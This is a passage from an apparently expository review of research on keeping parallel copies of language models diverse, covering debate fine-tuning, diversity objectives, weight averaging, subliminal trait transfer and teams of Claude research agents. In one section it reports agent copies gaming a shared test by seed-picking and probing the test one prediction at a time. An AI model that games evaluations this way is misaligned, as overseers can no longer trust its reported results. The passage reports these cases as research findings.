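| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.8% |
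| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 57.4% |

The full method beat the shared fine-tune on all four models, by 2 to 5 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single gain.

However, without the critics, the separate generators did no better than the shared fine-tune, so giving each copy different training data was not enough to improve results. The critics may have helped because they had learned to revise answers, not because the three of them differed from one another. Subramaniam and colleagues don't report a group with one shared generator and one shared critic, which would be needed to test this.

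The advantage grew when Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the process. Over five rounds, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the copies shared a single fine-tune, accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell. The researchers think the single model settled on a small range of responses.

They used four measures to check whether the separate copies stayed varied:

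- how improbable one copy found another copy's answers
- the distance between the answers' embeddings
- how often the copies' final answers disagreed
- how much the probabilities of the copies' answers differed when another model scored them

On all four measures, the separately trained copies kept or increased their variety, while the copies of a single fine-tuned model became more alike.

Three of these measures could partly reflect style. Disagreement between final answers is closer to what a group needs, but it doesn't show whether the copies make different mistakes. If all the copies share a misconception, the majority answer will be wrong, and the method will train every copy to repeat it.

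Subramaniam and colleagues also tried ways to get variety that took less compute. Raising the shared model's temperature to 2 didn't match the full method. Giving each copy a unique label in its prompt gave 50.8% with Llama-3, slightly below the 51.6% for debate without fine-tuning. But a label doesn't specify how a copy should behave, so detailed instructions would have been a fairer comparison.

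The method also needs a lot of graphics memory, between 120 and 240 gigabytes for the open models, although none of them had more than 8 billion weights.

### Training objectives that reward variety

An operator can also change what the training rewards. Chen and colleagues turned their explanation of overtraining into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It estimates how much each problem could still add to the chance of success over $k$ attempts. If a copy's chance of solving a problem is $p$, the benefit of raising $p$ slightly is:

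$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Because $p$ is unknown, the training program averages this benefit over the values of $p$ that fit the model's eight attempts. With the researchers' choice of $k=16$, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. One success lowers the weight to 2.1, two to 0.66 and three to 0.19. The program skips problems with four or more. When all eight attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce, so the program makes those attempts less likely, which makes others more likely.

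These are the results for a model with 7 billion weights, where "ordinary" means a standard form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE:

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Gating, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Ordinary, 256 attempts | Gating, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
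| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method kept most of the improvement on a single attempt without losing the base model's range. It didn't clearly extend that range, since the only large gain over the base model, on AIME, was three problems out of 30. The results are also partly due to an earlier technique that the researchers combined with the method, which gives less weight to correct attempts.

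This objective rewards solving more problems, not solving each one in more ways. Dierking and colleagues propose an objective that sets the mix of answers directly. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training then maximises the reward while keeping the model close to that mix. If the model has to match the mix exactly, the best solution is:

$$p(y) = q(s)\,p^*(y \mid s)$$

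Here $s$ is the perspective that answer $y$ expresses, $q(s)$ is the share the developer chose for it, and $p^*(y \mid s)$ is how ordinary post-training would distribute answers within that perspective. A laboratory could ask for 60% sulphides, 30% polymers and 10% anything else, and training would still favour the better proposals within each group.

In practice, another language model judges which perspective each answer expresses. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the method improved the reward on one cultural difference while moving the model closer to the chosen mix on another. But the developer has to name the perspectives in advance, so they could use the method to stop a model from leaving out polymers, but not to make it include a class of materials that nobody had thought of.

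### Why fine-tuned copies can often be averaged

Fine-tuned copies can behave differently while their weights remain close together. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) showed this for image models. They fine-tuned one model several times with different settings, then averaged the weights to make what they called a model soup. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more compute to run.

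A simple approximation helps to explain why this works. Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the raw scores that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the possible next words after the text $x$. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the new scores are approximately:

$$\ell_{\theta+\delta}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

$J(x)$ records how much each score responds to a small change in each weight. If two copies' weights have changed by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, averaging the weights gives a change of $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$. The averaged model's scores are then roughly the average of the two copies' scores, as in an ensemble.

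The approximation fails when the changes are too large. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* by adding random noise to a model's weights. When the typical change was 0.001, the approximation correctly predicted about 90% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's top word. At 0.006, it predicted only 25%.

Models trained separately from random starting weights usually can't be combined like this, because they may store the same abilities in different places. Suppose one part of a network responds to sulphides and another to polymers, and in a second network these roles are swapped. After averaging, both parts respond equally to sulphides and polymers, so the network can't distinguish them. Successful averaging is therefore a sign that fine-tuned copies still organise their knowledge in much the same way.

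### Random changes to the weights

Small random changes to the weights can alter what a model is good at. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In the larger models, more of the random changes improved performance on a given task. A copy that improved at one task often got worse at others.

Gan and Isola measured specialisation by ranking 500 changed copies on seven tasks and checking how closely the rankings agreed. Their specialisation score is 0 if every task ranks the copies in the same order, and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. The score rose with model size. But the rankings would also be unrelated if the changes had no real effect and each copy's results on each task were due to chance, so a high score isn't enough by itself to show that the copies have different skills.

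The method still produced results competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 changed copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on some practice questions and had them vote. Part of the improvement came from presenting answers in the format the test required. For a model with 3 billion weights on grade-school mathematics, format accounted for 19.0 points of the gain and solving new problems for 12.3.

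The changes to the weights may not have been necessary, however. Dufour and colleagues left the weights alone and gave each copy a fixed random bias for or against every word in its vocabulary. A copy might always be slightly too fond of "polymer" and slightly averse to "therefore". They again kept the 50 best copies and had them vote. They also tried a vote among 50 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.7, and an average of the weights of 50 changed copies. These are some of their results for an Olmo model with 7 billion weights:

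| Task | Plain model | Averaged weights | Vote, changed weights | Vote, word biases | Vote, ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.5% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 62.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 36.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Programming | 64.3% | 66.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

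Ordinary samples did about as well as the changed copies on most of these tasks, so random weight changes added little beyond what new sampling seeds provide. With weaker models, choosing the best copies helped. But the word biases can be chosen the same way, so this is not evidence that changing the weights has a special benefit.

Averaging the weights removed almost all the gain, because the random changes mostly cancelled out. The average of 50 unrelated changes is about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14%, as large as each one, so the averaged model is close to the original. Fine-tuning, by contrast, moves copies in useful directions that can survive averaging.

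Dufour and colleagues only tested language models with up to 7 billion weights. Gan and Isola found more specialists as models grew, so larger models could still benefit in ways that word biases don't reproduce. But a copy that is better at chemistry and worse at mathematics may not approach a chemistry problem differently.

### Traits that pass between copies

Copies that share a starting point can also pick up each other's traits from seemingly unrelated text, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The trait generally didn't pass between models that had started from different weights.

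The earlier approximation suggests a reason. Suppose the first copy's weights have changed by $\delta$, and a second copy, still at the start, learns to match its word scores on some text. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the second copy's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the first copy's change is:

$$\delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\bigr) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

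The overlap is never negative, so imitation tends to move the second copy in the same direction as the first, whatever the text is about. A model with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

This could make it hard to keep specialised copies different. If a laboratory trains its sulphide copy on reports by its polymer copy, the sulphide copy may pick up the polymer copy's general preferences as well as the facts. The copies could instead read each other's reports as context, which wouldn't change their weights. Subramaniam and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem because each copy trains on its own answers, but the later answers draw on what the other copies wrote.

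### New seeds for fine-tuning and for full training

The simplest way to get different weights is to repeat the same fine-tuning with a new seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times with different seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But on pairs of sentences that swapped who did what, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

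A new fine-tuning seed can change which mistakes a model makes, even when its score on the usual test stays the same. These differences may be smaller in modern assistants, which can already do most tasks before fine-tuning begins. BERT, by contrast, needed a new output layer that began with random weights, and it had to learn the task largely from the fine-tuning data.

Retraining the whole model with a new seed gives it a different starting point, so its internal organisation can differ too. It might therefore make more independent mistakes than a new fine-tune would, but it would still learn from the same data, with the same gaps and errors. Even models from different companies, which differ in data and design as well as seeds, make correlated mistakes, so changing only the seed would probably leave at least as much correlation.

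Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest open models had 32 billion. Leading models are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning, so their outputs could lose more range, or less if companies already train to prevent this. None of these studies measured whether errors are less correlated between separately fine-tuned copies of a leading model than between copies with different prompts. A laboratory could test this with a hundred questions and a few fine-tunes, but only a company that builds such models could add full retraining to the comparison, and each new seed would cost as much as training another model.

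## Research agents given the same or different starting points

Copies that do research for days have more chances to diverge than copies that answer a single question, because each one runs its own experiments, and the results stay in its context and affect what it tries next. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on an open problem in AI safety. Each copy in one team got a different direction to start from, while the copies in another team did not.

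### Nine copies working on one problem

The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The teacher, with 0.5 billion weights, and the student, with 4 billion, had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The copies could use the teacher's judgments, some of which were wrong, but couldn't see the correct answers.

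The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $c$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and $s$ is its accuracy under the method being tested. If $w$ is 60% and $c$ is 80%, a method that brings $s$ to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23.

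Each copy had its own workspace and shared its findings and code with the others. The directed team's starting directions were deliberately vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one copy was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another to reweight the training data. This team reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The undirected copies soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7.

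To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use across the team at each moment. This entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of ideas, the score Schaeffer and colleagues used for time metaphors.

If all nine copies work on self-training, the entropy is 0 bits. If five work on self-training, two on combining several models and two on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), it is 1.44 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally popular families. Nine copies in nine different families would give 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine copies. In the trial, entropy collapsed quickly in the undirected team but not in the directed one.

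Some of this difference was built in, because the directions roughly matched the families. For example, a copy told to reweight the data will naturally produce ideas that Claude classifies as "confidence weighting". The lasting variety is more informative, because the copies were free to abandon their directions and could see which of their teammates' methods scored well.

The study's main weakness is that it had only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues calculated margins of error for the entropy by resampling individual copies, but copies that read each other's posts aren't independent, and one persuasive early post could influence all nine. A gap of roughly 0.3 in PGR is large, but it would take more teams to estimate how often a gap that size arises by chance.

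The directions may also have helped because the researchers who supplied them passed on some of their own knowledge, like the chemist who assigns ten copies to sulphides. If one direction contained a good hint, a single copy could have found the winning method and the other copies would have learned it through the forum. Giving every member of the undirected team all nine directions would have separated the effect of the hints from the effect of spreading the copies out.

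The score also needs careful interpretation because the copies could submit predictions to the same test as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the test. The top method still worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

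Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the copies' most effective method, but the technical account says it had scored 0.78. The result gives reason to doubt that such methods transfer well, but nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

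### Whether a model can write its own directions

If people have to write the directions, a company running a million copies will need many people to do it. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance instead, but the copies made much slower progress. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and copies that committed to them wasted time. The pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training, much like the undirected team's own ideas. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

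This preliminary test changed both who wrote the starting points and how specific they were. The human directions were vague and Claude's ideas were specific, so the specificity may have caused the worse results. A fairer test would ask Claude for nine vague directions and give one to each copy. Models can evidently produce such lists. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a Claude agent read the literature and divide the known methods for each problem into seven to ten families. They used the families only to label ideas afterwards, but an operator could just as easily assign one to each copy at the start.

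### A repeat with more teams

The same follow-up contains a better-controlled test of different starting points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 copies look for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. In this test, the fault was giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Seven teams started with no human idea. In another seven, all five copies started from the same idea, written by an experienced safety researcher. In the last seven, each copy started from an idea from a different researcher.

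The human ideas didn't help. Average scores for teams given a shared idea, different ideas or no idea stayed within each other's margins of error, and the teams with no idea finished highest. Different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits over eight families of methods, against 1.5 bits for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to a team drawing 92% of its recent methods from one family and 8% from another.

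Copies given different starting points can still converge. Because the variety disappeared so early, the experiment can't show whether lasting variety would have raised the scores. In the trial with nine copies, the variety lasted, and that team did much better.

Several things besides chance could explain the different outcomes. The follow-up gave each copy a complete proposal and told it to implement that first, then to improve it, or drop it if something else clearly worked better. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" is harder to exhaust, because a copy can keep finding new ideas within it. All the teams in the follow-up also began with the same literature survey, which four other agents had written. Finally, the copies may have converged on one family of methods because it is the best way to fix jailbreaks.

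A more recent trial shows that this convergence can be strong without preventing success. For *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 turn a small base model into a general assistant, and gave them no research advice. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of worked reasoning. They later tried alternatives but dropped them because they scored lower. After 104 hours, their model scored 67.3 on the development tests, against 66.5 for the official assistant version from the base model's developer. On tests the copies had never seen, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9.

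Zhou and colleagues consider the small number of different ideas the clearest limit on the team. But they did not compare it with a more varied team, so the copies may just have recognised the best data early. The copies matched the official model by combining known methods, and early agreement might do more harm on a problem that nobody has solved before.

### Identical copies that settle in different places

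Copies that start out identical don't always converge. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of one agent on the same programming problem without letting them share anything. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained even after a lot more computing.

To see whether the copies were using different approaches, Cai and colleagues had a language model describe what each program does, which removed clues from coding style. The model then compared the descriptions three at a time, judging which of two was closer in approach to the third, and software turned the judgments into a map. Cai and colleagues marked five regions, which they call idea basins, on the map of the eight copies, and most copies stayed within one basin throughout. Across five problems, the maps correctly predicted 85% of comparisons held back for testing, compared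 with 50% for guessing.

This seems to contradict the undirected team, whose nine copies all ended up with similar ideas. One likely reason is that those copies could read each other's results. The measures also differ in how finely they divide ideas. Two versions of self-training belong to the same one of Wen and colleagues' eleven families, but they could fall in separate basins on Cai and colleagues' map.

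In these runs, chance sends a copy towards one approach, and its own history then seems to keep it there. Cai and colleagues tested a way of breaking this hold. At set points, they copied the agent's files into four new copies, but deleted the conversation in which it had recorded its reasoning. The four worked separately for a while, and the one with the best score carried on alone until the next split. On 11 research and engineering tasks, with the same total budget for each method, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

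| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.45 |
| Clear the conversation, no splitting | 0.55 |
| Split into four, keep the conversation | 0.57 |
| Split into four and clear the conversation | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation improved the agent's results even though it added no new information. Old reasoning can evidently hold a copy back even while the files it has produced remain useful. Four independent runs from the start, each with a quarter of the budget, did only slightly better than one long run (0.54 against 0.47, on a set of 13 tasks that included these 11). Dividing a budget among identical copies may therefore help little, since each short search may stop before it makes progress.

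Splitting and clearing had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. One long run did better on the other task, a codebreaking problem. All 13 tasks have automatic scores, so only one copy needs to succeed.

### Whether variety leads to success

None of these trials isolates the effect of variety on results. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate it in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent can win medals by matching the scores of strong human entrants. They took up to the first five ideas from each run and measured variety as the entropy of the types of model the agent planned to train.

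Across 11,000 runs, agents with more varied ideas won more medals. But the runs formed two clusters, split by the strength of the language model. Agents using stronger ones, such as OpenAI's o3, won more medals and averaged 3.5 types of model in their first five ideas, against 2.8 for agents using weaker ones. A better language model may propose more methods and also write better code, so this correlation is weak evidence that variety causes success.

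The controlled experiment is more convincing. Audran-Reiss and colleagues took two agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and changed their instructions to ask for similar ideas instead of different ones. They ran both versions on 22 competitions, with ten seeds each. The share of competitions in which an agent tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent and 8.4 for the other.

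About half of this fall came from two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The agents told to repeat themselves kept trying to train the same model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other things. So a large part of the benefit of trying different things was that the agents didn't depend on one plan they couldn't carry out. Current models are much better programmers than DeepSeek-R1, so this benefit may be smaller for them.

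The experiment also reduced variety below its normal level, so it doesn't show that raising variety above that level would help. The new instructions removed a request to start simply and try more complex ideas later, so they changed more than variety. The ideas came from a single agent that could see its earlier proposals, whereas separate copies can't see each other's proposals.

Results from another set of machine-learning tasks are mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) reports that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. A later study with the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents and found almost no relationship between breadth of exploration and results on nine of its tasks. The correlation was 0.08, well within what chance would produce.

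In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's main runs, teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of the search, while the variety of their ideas stayed roughly level and then declined slightly. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But the same pattern would appear even if variety made no difference, because early progress is nearly always easier and a best-so-far score can never fall.

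Wide exploration helps only if some of the extra ideas are good and the agent gives them enough time to work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that committed too early to unpromising approaches. The researchers had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, but another agent could waive the rule if it judged that they had explored enough.

### How shared context pulls copies together

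When copies talk to each other, the same text enters every copy's context. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects research proposals. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 copies discussed a topic in AI research, and each discussion ended in one written proposal. For each kind of group, the researchers ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics. They calculated the effective number of distinct proposals from the similarities between embeddings, as for the K* score.

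Groups of copies acting as junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08 for variety. Groups acting as experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of any arrangement tested, although a language model rated their proposals slightly higher for quality (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88).

This result is less bad for personas than it sounds, because the score compares proposals from different discussions rather than the ideas of copies within one discussion. Copies playing a physicist, a biologist and an economist may each have a distinct idea but reach much the same compromise in every discussion. Senior personas gave more variety than junior ones when the copies spoke as equals, so seniority alone wasn't the problem.

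Increasing the group size from three to seven raised the effective number of proposals only from about 3.1 to about 3.3, judging by the ratios that Chen, Tong and colleagues report.

Their conclusion that the loss of variety comes mainly from how the copies interact, and not from the model, is too strong. When they tried GPT-5.1, its proposals stayed in the same narrow area whatever personas the copies had and whichever copies talked to each other. Interaction can reduce a model's variety, but a better discussion format can't add variety the model lacks.

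### Separate memories, separate reading and later sharing

Sharing also helps the copies, so the obvious remedy of stopping it has a drawback. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on flattery, the team achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. They ran each version only once, and repeated runs differed by more than this. Still, other evidence points the same way. In Athanor, every new best model after the first 21 hours combined training from several copies. In early trials, Wen and colleagues got the best results when each copy had every teammate's findings in its own workspace, where it could come across results it hadn't thought to look for.

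Copies with separate memories still converge if they read the same things. Each of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's copies began every new attempt in a fresh session, and its only memory was a file of notes on its own past work. The copies still converged, presumably because every session began with the same survey and the same leaderboard. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used one type of training. A leaderboard is particularly likely to cause convergence because every copy can see which idea is winning before the others have had much time to develop.

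Delayed sharing is a compromise. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested a version in which each copy writes down its ideas before it reads anyone else's, a technique that human committees also use. These groups began with clearly more varied ideas than groups in ordinary discussion. Splitting the copies into subgroups helped later on, with more variety midway through and more serious criticism in the second half. (With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, but that comparison also involved different personas.)

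Cai and colleagues' method also delays sharing, because the four copies work alone before the best one's files pass to the next round. It discards whatever the other three learned, which seems wasteful. A laboratory could keep the periods of separate work but have all the copies exchange short reports at the end of each. No study here compared different delays on the same research problem, so there is little evidence on how long copies should work alone.

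An operator can also leave the copies connected and reject ideas that are too predictable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner let copies test a method only if another model, after searching the literature, rated it surprising enough. On flattery, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, and the method beat the normal run's result. On power seeking, novelty rose from 42 to 66 and the result was about the same. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for flattery was worse than its predecessor. The filter clearly changed what the copies tried, but it is uncertain whether it led to better methods.

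Giving each copy different material to read is the remedy with the most direct support from theory, since it can provide facts that the weights don't contain. The best evidence on the effect of doing this comes from a study that compared AI-generated ideas with human research.

### Comparison with human researchers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, from battery materials to sociology. Each run started from one of 11,520 reading lists, each containing the titles and abstracts of five related papers. Tang and Yang used five models and five procedures for developing an idea. Every procedure included instructions to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before".

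The ideas were still more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. The average embedding distance between two ideas was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between two papers. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the study. Even ideas from two different models were closer together than human papers, with an average distance of 0.570.

A gap of 7.5% is modest, and the comparison favours the humans in two ways. The human papers were the ones on the reading lists, and an idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them, closer to the middle of the field than any one paper. The AI ideas were written by a few models, while the papers had thousands of authors with their own styles, which embeddings partly reflect. A fairer baseline would be ideas from scientists who had read the same five abstracts.

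Tang and Yang varied the copies' contexts but didn't measure how much variety this added. Measuring it would require a comparison group in which every copy in an area reads the same five papers. Their other results suggest that a copy's reading strongly affects its ideas. The average distance between an idea and the centre of its reading list was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five, though the human papers would be expected to be further away because they needed to cite only one. Copies that could search for more papers moved further from their lists than copies that couldn't. An operator can therefore probably steer copies towards different topics by giving them different papers.

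The papers that agents read seem to determine their research questions more than their methods. A language model labelled only 10.5% of the ideas as having a research question that was missing from the five papers, but 90.4% as including a new method. This is a bad sign for laboratories that want copies to find new problems. A laboratory that already knows it wants a better electrolyte mostly needs new methods, although the labels don't show whether these methods were any good.

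Smaller comparisons suggest that AI ideas often resemble the first things an expert would try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that researchers from two original papers reviewed agents' work on the same questions, and both noted that the agents' hypotheses were similar to their own initial approaches. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers. For deception, the best human idea and the copies' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The copies' best methods scored higher than the best human ideas on all seven faults that the researchers worked on, but the copies could test and revise about 150 methods per fault, while the researchers couldn't test theirs.

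People may add the most variety by choosing the problems. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating product ideas with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas. The next most varied came from having a person identify a problem and the AI propose the solution. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder produced much less variety, perhaps because it applied the same notion of boldness each time.
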